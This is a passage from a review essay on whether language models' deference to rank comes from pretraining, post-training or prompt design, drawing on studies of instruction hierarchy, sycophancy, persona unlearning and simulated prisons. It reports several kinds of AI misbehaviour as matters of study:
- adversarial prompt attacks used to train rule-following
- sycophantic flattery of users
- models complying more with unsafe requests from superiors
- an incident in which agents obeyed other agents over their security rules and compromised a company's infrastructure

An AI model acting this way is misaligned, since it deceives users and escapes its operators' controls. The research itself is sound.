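OpenAI now trains its models to follow the ranking in its *Model Spec*. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a maths tutor whose developer has told it to help without revealing answers. When a user asks for just the answer to an equation, the tutor should offer a first step instead. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Start with B, the set of acceptable replies so far, and go down the ranking. If C is the set of replies that satisfy the next instruction, then

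B becomes B ∩ C if at least one reply is in both sets; otherwise B stays as it is.

The tutor can't both reveal the answer and withhold it, so it ignores the user's instruction. If the user had asked for help in French, the tutor could have followed both instructions.

Guo and colleagues train a model against an attacking model. Each task has a simple high-priority instruction, such as a ban on revealing a PIN, and a short program that checks whether a reply complies. The attacker writes a low-priority message meant to make the trained model break the rule, tries it out and revises it. Reinforcement learning then rewards the trained model for replies that pass the check. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, so the model can't succeed by refusing everything.

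After this training, GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Human attackers who could refine their attempts succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the new one. Compliance rose from 84% to 95% when system and user instructions conflicted, but stayed at 86% when system and developer instructions conflicted. The model became slightly worse at ordinary conversation, where its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71% to 66%.

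Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, applied the practice to open-weight models from two makers other than OpenAI, training them on puzzles with no social content. In one puzzle, the system message is an instruction to put the user's message inside XML tags, while the user's message is an instruction to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The right reply is the user's message inside XML tags. The team built 9,544 such examples and used DPO to train the models to prefer the right replies.

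The measure divides performance in a conflict by performance on the same task without one. It rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B, on tests that included access rules, tool results and six languages. Training a model to rank sources can therefore change its behaviour on tasks very different from the training examples, even when those examples mention no people. This is good evidence that post-training can produce broad authority-like behaviour. It is also consistent with the higher scores of OpenAI's models on conflicts between system and user messages in *Control Illusion*.

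It's less clear that the habit extends to human ranks, such as chief executive and intern. Training in message priority partly teaches the opposite, because a user who claims to be a professor still has only a user's priority. Guo and colleagues' training made the model better at resisting a fake system message that gave the attacker authority, one of the attacks they had held back for testing. Such training might reduce deference to claimed rank. None of these papers measured an authority gap between human ranks before and after training.

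The training is also incomplete. Chen and colleagues describe a recent incident in which OpenAI agents, during an evaluation, compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the agents had treated messages from other agents as permission to override security rules in their system messages.

### How preference training rewards agreement

Preference training may unintentionally produce deference, including sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that a 2024 analysis of Anthropic's preference data by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found human raters more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering.

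Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a bias in ratings becomes a bias in the model. They study the standard method, which maximises reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. In the ideal case, the probability of a reply y after training is

P_after(y) ∝ P_before(y) × e^(β·r(y)),

where r(y) is the reward model's score and β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores.

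Suppose a model endorses a user's false claim 30% of the time, and the reward model scores every endorsement one point higher than every correction. If β, the weight training gives to reward, is 1, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by e (about 2.7), and the rate rises to 54%. If the starting rate were 1%, the same training would raise it only to 2.7%. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement increases exactly when replies that agree have a higher average value of e^(β·r), where r is the reward, than replies that correct. In their experiments, such reward gaps were common and changed behaviour in every configuration tested.

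The bias can arise without human raters. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) followed OLMo-3-7B through its post-training and found that its rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO, then stayed level through the final round of reinforcement learning. The preference data combined pairs judged by a GPT model with "delta learning" pairs, which match a stronger model's reply with a weaker model's. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less than half the effect of the full dataset, while training on the delta-learning pairs alone produced a larger effect than the full dataset.

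The ratio between the sycophancy rates of the models that wrote the preferred and rejected replies predicted the trained model's sycophancy. This held for two base models and two training pipelines. Sycophancy can pass through neutral data, so a developer could remove every flattering example and still teach a model to agree. This is the best evidence so far that a deferential habit follows the tuning data.

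Preference training doesn't always have the largest effect. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had blamed the poster in every case. Tülu 3, an assistant built on Llama-3.1-8B, already sided with the poster more than 95% of the time after instruction tuning, and preference training added only a few points. The base models gave almost the same verdict on every post, so their scores are little evidence of what they had learned before instruction tuning.

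All of this concerns agreement with the user, not deference to rank. A model that agrees with everyone has no authority gap. Training could create the gap only by rewarding agreement with professors more than agreement with students, or by acting on a difference between the two that was already in the model.

### Removing a persona by further training

If post-training can produce a persona's behaviour, it should also be able to remove it. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Persona Unlearning* with six models and five personas: sycophantic, hallucinating, impolite, apathetic and evil. None of these personas involves rank, but the experiments show how thoroughly training can change a role.

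Their method, PACE, starts from pairs of replies to the same question, one in the unwanted persona and one in a desirable alternative. As in steering, the average difference in activations between the two gives a direction. PACE then adjusts the model's weights so that prompting for the unwanted persona no longer moves the activations far along that direction. It also moves the rest of the activations towards those that a prompt for the desirable alternative produces, so that the model still answers sensibly.

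The researchers scored the models from 0, where the persona dominates every reply, to 100, where no trace of it remains. When system prompts asked for the sycophantic persona, Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.6 before the training and 100 afterwards. Qwen3.5-9B went from 0.5 to 79.6, and Gemma-4-12B from 0.2 to 77.9. Llama's average on four tests of general ability fell from 68.7 to 65.8. The impolite persona stayed absent from Llama's replies when the researchers translated the prompts into four other languages.

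Some of the sycophantic persona survived in Llama. Its score fell from 99.5 to 75.5 when an attacking model rewrote the request five times for each question and the researchers counted the worst result. An older method sharply reduced Llama's ability to reproduce its earlier rude answers but barely reduced its rudeness. Similarly, training a model not to give particular deferential replies could still leave it deferential.

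These results show that training can suppress a role, but not which stage created it, since weight changes could remove a habit learned in either stage. The near-zero starting scores fit the persona selection model, which Li and colleagues accept, but a model that had simply learned to obey would also score near zero, because the prompts explicitly asked for the unwanted behaviour.

### What pretraining may have supplied

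The main objection to the training view is that post-training may only bring out what pretraining supplied. The mathematics of preference training partly supports this objection, because the method reweights replies the starting model could already produce. It has little effect where the starting model almost never agrees, as in the 1% example.

The same formula shows how a general taste for agreement could widen an authority gap, even if raters don't favour authority figures. Suppose a base model endorses a false claim 30% of the time when a physician makes it and 10% when a student does. If raters give agreement the same one-point reward as before in both cases, training raises the rates to 54% and 23%, and the gap grows from 20 percentage points to 31.

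If the base model instead endorses both speakers 30% of the time, and raters reward agreement only with physicians, the rates become 54% for the physician and 30% for the other speaker, a gap of 24 points. The two finished assistants would look much alike, although the first assistant's gap was already present in its base model and the second's came from the raters' preferences. An experimenter would need the base model or the preference data to tell them apart.

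The objection is weaker for message priority, which has no close counterpart in ordinary text. The small models that Chen and colleagues tested struggled with their puzzles before training, so post-training clearly adds something there. For role authority, pretraining more likely supplies the knowledge of how each role behaves, and post-training affects how strongly the model acts on it. To support the training view, researchers would then have to show that most of the gap comes from this effect of post-training.

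### What the training view predicts

If post-training produces most of the gap, the speaker's rank should have little effect on a base model's output in the matched hospital scenes proposed earlier, and the gap should appear once instruction tuning begins. A large gap in the base model would be strong evidence against this view.

The evidence on speaker authority is mixed. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) measured how often five models accepted a wrong claim from an authority, and found that instruction tuning had a pronounced and consistent effect. Yet the base version of Llama-3.1 deferred more often when several authorities agreed than any of the models did with a single authority. This appears to count against the prediction, but several authorities also repeat the wrong answer several times, and a model that predicts text may continue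 a repeated answer regardless of who gives it. Separating the effects of authority and repetition would require a comparison in which several strangers make the same claims.

The gap should also depend on the tuning data. In a cross-tuning experiment, assistants that share an instruction dataset should have similar gaps even if their base models differ, which is the reverse of what the learned-from-text view predicts. Changing who wins arguments in the preference data should also change the gap. The findings on sycophantic agreement in OLMo-3 fit this pattern, but those experiments didn't vary the speaker's rank.

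Finally, if rank works mainly as an instruction, an explicit order should matter more than a title when the two conflict. In Barkett's task, an experimenter could call one model the senior expert and the other the junior trainee, then state that the trainee's judgement takes precedence. The senior expert should then defer. If it still holds its position, the title has an influence that obedience to the prompt doesn't explain.

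## The case that prompts and measurements produce the pattern

Both earlier explanations assume that models have a stable tendency to respond to rank. A third explanation is that many tests create the pattern they measure. A prompt describes how a guard or a chief physician behaves, the model writes accordingly, and the experimenter counts the described behaviour as an effect of the role. If so, removing the description may leave little role-based behaviour for pretraining or post-training to explain.

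### Demand characteristics

The psychologist Martin Orne coined the term "demand characteristic" to describe how people infer a study's purpose and adjust their behaviour to suit it. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) applies the idea to simulated societies of language models and reruns five influential experiments under stricter rules to show how such flaws can bias or invalidate the results.

The best-known human example is the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, in which Philip Zimbardo and colleagues assigned students to be guards or prisoners and the guards became abusive. According to *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment, again* (2019), the investigators held an orientation session the day before and let the guards know they expected hostile behaviour. In *Revisiting the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2018), Bartels, Fischer and colleagues gave some people the suggestive wording from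 that session and others only basic information about the study. The suggestive wording led to more hostile and oppressive responses. In *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019), Le Texier found further support for this criticism in the experiment's archives and in interviews with 15 participants.

Language-model versions of the experiment can contain even plainer cues. The optional prompt text in *I Want to Break Free!* (2024) includes a statement that the researchers want to replicate the "infamous Stanford Prison Experiment" and a warning that the conversation may become abusive. Westover (2026), in *Algorithmic Authority*, instructed models to "stay in character" and described one guard as someone who "believes deviance should be punished firmly". If the model then punishes prisoners firmly, it is following that description, and the guard role itself may have had no effect.

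One result from *I Want to Break Free!* helps to separate the effect of a guard's rank from the effect of how the guard is described. Sciascia, who interviewed the study's lead author, reports that conversations became 25% more toxic when the guard's assigned personality was abusive and 12% less toxic when it was respectful. Both guards had the same rank, so rank can't explain why toxicity rose with one and fell with the other.

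People in an experiment have to guess what the experimenter wants, but the experimenter tells an assistant in writing, and its developer has trained it to comply. The measurement view therefore partly overlaps with the training view. But compliance with a description is poor evidence about the effect of rank, because an experimenter could give the same description to a prisoner or a librarian.

### Prompts that describe the measured behaviour

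A result can look very stable when the prompt supplies it. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven models could maintain an assigned persona. The personas were adults with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms, and a control condition had no persona. They wrote each persona as an ordinary description, as ratings on a 7-point scale, and as a paraphrase. In each of 3,473 separate conversations, a model described a typical workday and filled in an ADHD questionnaire about itself. Three language models then rated the workday description for symptoms without seeing the persona prompt.

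The persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in the questionnaire scores and 89.5% in the raters' scores. The choice of model accounted for at most 2.6%, and the prompt format for less than 1%. But the high-symptom prompt describes a person who loses focus, misplaces things, forgets appointments and interrupts others, so the experiment mostly shows that models can act on a list of symptoms they have just read. Hiding the prompt from the raters doesn't solve this, because the workday they rate repeats its contents.

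In the control condition, where models had no persona and no list, they gave themselves 14.7 out of 36 on the questionnaire, while the raters gave their workdays only 2.2. The two scores were much closer for the moderate persona, at 18.5 and 15.6, where the prompt had supplied the content for both measures.

Prompt format accounts for a small share of the variance, mainly because the low and high personas are so far apart, but it can still make a large difference. On the questionnaire, the high and moderate personas were 7.1 points apart with the ordinary description and 15.0 with the 7-point ratings. The formats probably weren't equivalent, because the ratings version called moderate symptoms "mild". Still, an experimenter measuring an authority gap this way could double it by changing the format.

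In a second experiment, with 1,370 longer conversations, the raters' average score for high-symptom personas fell from 17.5 at the sixth turn to 14.0 at the eighteenth, while the questionnaire score stayed at about 28. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues note that the conversation may have moved to topics where symptoms show less. A model can also answer a questionnaire directly from its prompt, no matter how far its behaviour has drifted.

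None of these personas involves rank. *Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) comes closer by simulating a surgical department. Seven agents discussed 20 published cases of degenerative cervical myelopathy, in which wear in the neck compresses the spinal cord. The case reports were identical in every run, and only the prompts for the chair, who made the decision, and the chair's deputy changed. The chair had either no persona or an autocratic, avoidant or consultative one. Each persona had one version with rules of conduct and another with only character traits, to test what happens when the prompt doesn't spell out the conduct.

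| Chair | Behaviour | No persona | Rules of conduct | Traits only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocratic | Operated now | 57% | 93% | 77.5% |
| Autocratic | Share of warning signs left unaddressed | 50.0% | 71.8% | 50.1% |
| Autocratic | Plan included a fallback | 98% | 40% | 100% |
| Avoidant | Operated now | 57% | 2% | 15% |
| Avoidant | Asked for more tests first | 42% | 95% | 82.5% |
| Avoidant | Involved the family in the decision | 0% | 78% | 7.5% |

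The rules nearly dictated some of these results. They told the avoidant chair to seek further evidence, prefer the non-operative option and shift the decision onto the family, and they forbade fast, high-risk decisions. With the traits-only prompts, which omitted the rules and words such as "surgery", "test", "family" and "delay", the autocratic persona kept 57% of its effect on immediate surgery and the avoidant persona kept 76%. The effects on fallback plans and unaddressed warning signs disappeared, and the effect on family involvement nearly did. Bai and colleagues suggest that alignment training may suppress conduct that breaks medical norms, but also note that the rules name these behaviours as actions.

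The surviving effects aren't free of demand characteristics either. The avoidant chair's traits include a tendency to "freeze" when a situation calls for one person's bold decision, which comes close to describing delay. But a description doesn't always produce the matching conduct. The autocratic chair's traits include an inclination to stop weighing evidence, yet that chair left no more warning signs unaddressed than a chair with no persona.

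All the chairs had the same rank, but the rate of immediate surgery ranged from 2% to 93% depending on how they were described. The experiment didn't measure the effect of an authority gap. But if an experimenter compared an autocratic chief with an anxious trainee, most of the difference in results could come from the adjectives rather than the difference in rank.

Bai and colleagues also show why consistent results can mislead. With no persona, all three runs agreed in 50% of cases, and the autocratic rules raised this to 85%. But a chair who chose surgery in 93.3% of runs, regardless of the case, would make three matching decisions about 0.933³ + 0.067³ = 81% of the time. Most of the consistency therefore came from choosing surgery for nearly every patient.

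### How far persona effects carry

If models respond to rank in general, the response should persist when the setting changes. Bai and colleagues cite *The Story Shapes the Agent* (Wang, Lester and Srivastava, 2026) for the finding that a task's story affects behaviour several times more than the persona does. Wang and colleagues built three text games with the same four stages and four kinds of action: reading documents, talking to characters, running tests and moving around. The model played a student tracing a disease outbreak, an engineer fixing an IT fault or a detective solving a diamond theft. Three models played 1,890 sessions in total, using ten personas. The personas were learning styles, such as methodical or sociable, rather than ranks.

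The game's story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variance in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. Models talked most in the medical game, read most in the IT game and ran the most tests in the detective game. Sensible adaptation does not fully explain these differences, because in the medical and detective games the favoured action was associated with lower success in two of the three models.

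Personas did matter within a game. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of ten personas was in use, a task where guessing would be right 10% of the time. The classifier was right 31.9% of the time when tested on the same game it was trained on, and 10.4% of the time when tested on a different game.

Some personas carried over between games better than others, and wording helps to explain why. A persona that "strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion" describes something the model can do in every game. When Wang and colleagues rewrote it in abstract terms, the average correlation between its behaviour in different games fell from 0.22 to 0.01. The new version used phrases such as "dialogic sense-making", so obscure language may have contributed to the drop. But removing the concrete action words from another persona also lowered its correlation, from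 0.86 to 0.37. This fits the surgical study, where several behaviours appeared only when the prompt named them.

Wang and colleagues attribute the effects of the stories to associations in pretraining text. Their results are consistent with models learning social behaviour from text, but they also suggest that the scene may matter more than the character, so an authority gap found in a hospital scene might not appear in an office scene.

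The way a prompt introduces a persona also affects the model's behaviour. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) found that using an interview format, or a name instead of an explicit demographic label, can reduce stereotyping in a model's portrayal of social groups.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, examined transfer between models as well as between prompts. They used 57 personal attributes and seven pairs of small open models, each pair consisting of a base model and a trained version of it. The model had to choose between answers A and B, and the effect of an attribute was the change it caused in

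log P(A) − log P(B).

For each attribute and type of question, the study estimated a "gain", the factor by which training multiplied the effect. It also tested whether gains from one pair of models helped predict the answers of another. In 40 of 42 transfers, these gains predicted worse than a single multiplier for all attributes, and the difference was significant in 29. A more flexible method was not significantly worse or better than the single multiplier in any transfer.

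Rewording the prompt caused similar problems. Gains refitted to the new wording predicted better than the original gains in all six pairs tested. Changing only the prompt's worked examples, or the country it mentioned, often did little harm.

These failures concern the detailed pattern of gains, but persona effects generally kept their direction after training. By analogy, an authority gap could favour the chief physician in every model and still vary greatly in size, so measuring the gap in one model or with one prompt is a poor guide to its size in another.

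Zhou and colleagues found that placing an attribute inside a full personal profile shrank its effect in base models to between 2% and 10% of its size in isolation. This is their most troubling result for short tests. Suppose an attribute on its own moves the probability of answer A from 50% to 73%, a change of 1 in the log odds. With 10% of that effect left, the probability would rise only to 52.5%. The shrinkage may come partly from the length of the prompt or the position of the attribute. Even so, the two-sentence hospital prompts could greatly overstate the effect of rank in a product whose system prompt is several pages long.

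### Personas and the people they describe

If a model has learned how people differ, information about a person should help it predict what that person does. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested this on Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants. They put a short interview before each transcript, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire results where available. Then they compared the probability the model gave to the participant's actual responses with and without the interview.

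The interview made almost no difference, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations, where a positive number means better prediction. Results were similar for base and instruction-tuned models, and were no better in studies of development, where age is known to matter. Because the base models gained so little, post-training can't be the main reason persona information failed to help.

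One limitation is that the transcripts contain the participants' earlier responses, which may reveal more about them than their age or nationality does. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing groups in US surveys. Their models got the direction of the difference between two groups right only 57–70% of the time, while two halves of the human sample agreed on the direction 95% of the time. A persona can evidently change a model's answers without making them much more like the answers of the people the persona describes.

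This is some evidence against the view that models learn authority from text, but neither study tested rank. A model could also respond to rank consistently but quite differently from a human.

### What remains when only the title changes

A role can have a reliable average effect even if it predicts individuals' behaviour poorly. Suppose senior physicians oppose a discharge in 55% of cases and trainees in 45%. Knowing someone's rank would reduce the average error in predicting a single decision only from 1 bit to 0.993 bits, but the 10-point difference would be clear over 10,000 decisions. Binz and colleagues themselves note that earlier studies found human-like responses to personas at the population level.

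Some effects also appear when the prompt describes no conduct. In *Belief in Authority*, a change of title alone made GPT-4o much less likely to agree with the previous speaker. Joswin and colleagues changed only the rank of the person who gave a wrong hint and scored the answers against an exam key, so the result couldn't have come from a rater's impression of tone. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* paired professions such as principal and teacher, or justice and lawyer. It reports that power affected persuasion and compliance with unsafe requests, although the effects varied.

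A title such as "judge" is itself a cue, but if every meaningful word counts as a demand characteristic, no experiment could show an effect of rank. When critics dismissed the Stanford experiment as role-play, Thayer and Saarni (1975) argued in *Demand characteristics are everywhere (anyway)* that real situations carry demand characteristics too. Real system prompts also carry them. If a company describes its assistant as a strict compliance officer who never gives way, customers will encounter the resulting behaviour even if a psychologist would attribute it to demand characteristics.

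The measurement view therefore works best as a criticism of particular experiments. It applies well to prompts that describe a punitive guard, and to Barkett's film-review task, where the large gap appeared only after the prompt stated whose judgement took precedence. It applies less well to the medical hints, where only a title changed and the scoring left little room for interpretation.

### What the measurement view predicts

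**The gap should shrink when the prompt contains only a title.** The invented hospital prompts give only titles, so a real test with them should find a gap well below the 30 points in the example. Describing the chief physician as decisive and the trainee as hesitant should widen the gap, and swapping the descriptions should reverse it. If a hesitant chief still opposed the discharge more often than a decisive trainee, rank would have an effect that the descriptions don't explain.

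**The gap should also shrink when the scorer doesn't know the roles.** A chief physician might write "No, he stays", and a trainee "Could we perhaps keep him in overnight?" Both oppose the discharge, but a scorer who knows the roles may count only the chief's reply. To prevent this, the experimenter could remove titles and forms of address, then have the scorer record only whether the writer wants the patient to stay.

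If the measurement view is right, any remaining gap should vary a lot with the wording and the story, and shrink when rank is one detail in a long prompt. If a title alone produces a gap of similar size across wordings and tasks under blind scoring, the view is wrong about that behaviour.

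## What agreement between different models can show

Researchers often respond to claims that a result is an artefact by repeating the experiment on models from other companies. Suppose GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek all become harsher when a prompt gives them the role of prison guard. Even though their makers train them differently, this agreement wouldn't necessarily rule out training as the cause or show that the behaviour comes from the way human text describes authority.

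Westover states this argument most plainly in *Algorithmic Authority*, a preprint about a simulated prison in which the prompts described some guards as believers in firm punishment. Westover concludes that role-based behaviour is not an artefact "of any particular training procedure". The data are too unreliable to support that or any other conclusion, but the argument still needs an answer because someone could make it again with better data.

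### A simulated prison with four models

Westover lists the models as GPT-5.1, Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each played 120 guards and 120 prisoners over 14 simulated days. Every character went through 36 scenes, such as a morning count or a cell search, for a total of 34,560 episodes (4 models × 240 characters × 36 scenes). The prompts gave each character a personality profile, including a score for right-wing authoritarianism, which combines submission to authority, aggression that authorities approve of and attachment to conventional norms. Two research assistants rated a fifth of the episodes for severity, from 0 for neutral requests to 10 for verbal abuse and humiliation. A classifier trained on their ratings scored the rest.

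Guards scored far higher than prisoners in all four models. Westover reports that the gap between the two averages was 2.34 to 3.12 times the typical spread within each group (Cohen's d). The guards that one model played harshly also tended to be harsh when the other models played them, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.71.

Authoritarianism had a weaker effect in Claude than in the other three models. A guard one standard deviation more authoritarian scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on severity in Claude, compared with 0.45 to 0.51 in the others. Westover attributes most of this difference to Anthropic's safety training. If that is right, training changed how strongly a persona affected behaviour, which does not fit well with the main conclusion. In the list of limitations, Westover also leaves open whether the role effects arise in pretraining or post-training.

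### Problems with the data

Westover reports collecting data from GPT-5.1 between 1 and 14 September 2025 and from Gemini 3 Pro between 15 and 28 September, through the companies' official developer interfaces. Neither model was public at the time. OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 on 12 November and planned to give developers access later that week (*GPT‑5.1*, 2025). Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai announced the preview of Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (2025). Westover doesn't mention early access. The dates or the model names may be wrong, in which case readers can't tell which models produced the results.

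The effect sizes also don't follow from the averages in the same table. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is

d = (M₁ − M₂) / √((SD₁² + SD₂²) / 2),

where M is a group's average and SD its standard deviation. GPT-5.1's guards averaged 6.84 with a standard deviation of 1.27, and its prisoners averaged 3.12 with a standard deviation of 0.89. That gives d = 3.72/1.10 = 3.39, but Westover reports 2.89. The table's t statistics imply a third set of values, since d = t × √(2/4,320) for two groups of 4,320 episodes.

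| Model | d as reported | d from the averages and standard deviations | d from the t statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.89 | 3.39 | 1.26 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 2.34 | 2.98 | 1.12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.76 | 3.11 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.12 | 3.81 | 1.37 |

All three sets would count as large effects, but they can't all describe the same data.

There are smaller errors too. The abstract gives the lowest correlation between models as 0.46, not 0.49. One passage attributes 42% of Claude's weaker trait effect to its narrower range of severity scores, and another attributes 26%. Westover reports that authoritarian guards made significantly more biased decisions about privileges (p = 0.027), but the printed counts give a p-value of about 0.09. Five references have a row of x's in place of a preprint's identifying number.

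The comparison between guards and prisoners would be flawed even if the arithmetic were correct, because the severity scale describes what guards do. A middling score requires a command with an implied consequence, such as losing yard time, and a higher score requires an explicit threat, such as isolation. Prisoners can insult a guard, but they can't withdraw privileges or threaten anyone with isolation. Guards would therefore score higher even if both characters were equally hostile.

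Westover calculated the correlations between models using only guards, so they don't measure the effect of being a guard. The models agreed on which guards were harsh, but the personality profiles already indicated this.

Westover also compares the results with Stanford-type human studies, which are a poor basis for comparison. FORRT's *Stanford Prison Experiment*, an open textbook chapter, presents the 1971 study as one answer to whether only a few pathological people oppress others or anyone might do so in the right circumstances. But the investigators had coached the guards, and Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Stanford Prison Experiment* concludes that taking on a role isn't enough to make people cruel. If the word "guard" alone made a model cruel, the model would be reproducing the popular story of the experiment more than an established fact about people.

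### Sounder simulations

Campedelli and colleagues ran a more careful prison simulation in *I Want to Break Free!*. A guard talked to a prisoner who wanted either an extra hour in the yard or to escape. In the 2024 version, five open-weight models each produced 400 conversations, with ten messages from the guard and nine from the prisoner. Mistral2 failed in 90.5% of its conversations and Mixtral in 72.75%, by swapping roles or speaking out of turn, so the researchers left both out of the analysis. The published version (2025) added GPT-4.1 and analysed 1,600 of 2,400 conversations.

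In the 2024 results, the guard was more toxic than the prisoner in almost every set-up. Anti-social behaviour also appeared when the prompt gave the characters no personality. Two automatic tools, one scoring toxicity and the other scoring harassment and violence, gave similar results. Telling the models about the Stanford experiment made little difference, so it is less likely that this cue produced the toxicity. These results are much better evidence than Westover's that the guard role has an effect, although the guard's prompt always included the goal of maintaining order and control.

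The exclusions limit what the agreement can show, because the comparison kept only models that could sustain the roles. Those models also differed in how often prisoners obtained the extra hour. Excluding failed conversations, the rate was 65% with Llama3, 50.5% with Command-r and 23% with Orca2. Toxicity usually stayed level or fell after the first few turns, whereas Westover reports that guards became more severe over time.

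In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi tested a wider range of hierarchies, using 14 pairs of roles such as head chef and sous chef or bishop and priest. They took the character descriptions from an existing collection. Human annotators saw a difference in status in 96.5% of the pairs. In all six models, speakers persuaded their partners 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points more often when they held the higher rank. Models also complied with unsafe requests 2.0 to 3.7 points more often when the request came from a superior.

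Other signs of rank varied between models. In human groups, leaders tend to say "we" more and "I" less than other members do. GPT-4.1 reproduced this pattern, and words such as "we" made up 3.7% of its output in high-ranking roles and 2.9% in low-ranking ones. Qwen2.5-7B and a Phi model showed no such difference. No model matched its partner's grammatical style significantly more in low-ranking roles than in high-ranking ones.

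The gaps in persuasion and compliance are small enough for bias in the scoring to matter. GPT-5 judged every conversation, and human annotators agreed with it in about four cases out of five. If GPT-5 slightly favoured principals over teachers when judging persuasiveness, that bias could produce a gap of a few points in every model.

### What separately built models share

Neither the six models nor the tests were independent, so the models' persuasion gaps can't be treated as separate coin tosses. If they could, and rank had no effect, all six gaps would favour the higher rank only 1 time in 64.

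| What the models or tests share | How it could produce agreement | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping pretraining text | Models learn the same associations with rank | Learned from human text |
| Transformer design | Similar networks may pick up similar patterns | None in particular |
| Similar post-training | Developers reward the same habits, such as obeying the prompt | Instruction and preference training |
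| Training on other models' outputs | A habit spreads from one company's model to another's | Whichever explains the first model |
| Identical prompts | Every model receives the same cue | Prompts and measurements |
| One judge | The same bias affects every score | Prompts and measurements |

Westover contrasts GPT's transformer with DeepSeek's "mixture-of-experts" design, but a mixture-of-experts language model is normally also a transformer, the standard network design for language models. It differs in that each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks.

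A habit could spread between companies even without distillation, since a GPT model judged some of OLMo-3's preference data.

Overlapping training text is a particular problem for replications of famous experiments. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) points out that this text describes the experiments in detail, including their expected results, and reports effects that appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. A model might recognise the experiment and act out the known result, or the name might work as an instruction. In either case, models from four companies could agree on how guards behave because they had all learned the same account of the 1971 Stanford prison experiment.

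Two results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Campedelli and colleagues found that naming the Stanford experiment made little difference, although a model may recognise a scene with a guard and a prisoner without the name. *Bias Cascade* (2026) tested whether simulated people reproduce known human effects, and found that giving the model historical material about classic studies did not improve its score (0.413, against 0.453 without it). Replication depended on the model and the wording of the prompt.

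### Shared errors and shared directions

Two accurate models will agree on many questions because both are right, so shared mistakes are better evidence of a common cause. If two models both get a four-option question wrong, and each picks one of the three wrong options at random, they will choose the same one a third of the time.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined three datasets, the largest covering 349 models, and found that models often agreed even when both were wrong. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer, with the same base architecture or of similar size. These and the other features in the analysis explained 34% to 62% of the variation in agreement. More accurate models also shared more errors, so the best models from each company may give less independent answers than weaker models do.

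Different companies' models can also repeatedly give the same wrong answer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all failed six of 46 hard science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, both usually gave it consistently across runs. The sample is small, and at least one comparison with chance wasn't statistically significant.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found stronger correlations. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini each forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions, and their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests overlapping data, similar preference training and the shared transformer design as possible causes. Some forecasts may also reflect answers that had leaked into the training data.

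A standard formula converts such correlations into a number of independent models. If n models have errors of equal spread and every pair has correlation ρ, averaging them reduces random error by as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models would. With n = 3 and ρ = 0.78, the result is about 1.2, so three forecasters are worth little more than one. Authority gaps may be less correlated than forecasting errors, but even with ρ = 0.5, the six models in the hierarchy simulation would count as only 1.7.

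Test conditions can make models look more alike than they are. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Beyond differences in overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the answer options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question, and it depended on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Little structure remained after allowing for this. Within a single model, errors on different questions were linked when all the questions shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt, but not when the model's answers were drawn independently.

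Ali's result shows that researchers need to vary the prompt before they attribute a common pattern to the models. It doesn't contradict the evidence on shared wrong answers, because two models can choose the same wrong option on a question without failing the same groups of questions.

Models may also resemble one another internally. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B on two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. The models' activations have different sizes and arrangements, so the researchers used neutral text to fit a map from one model to another:

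h_B ≈ M·h_A + b,

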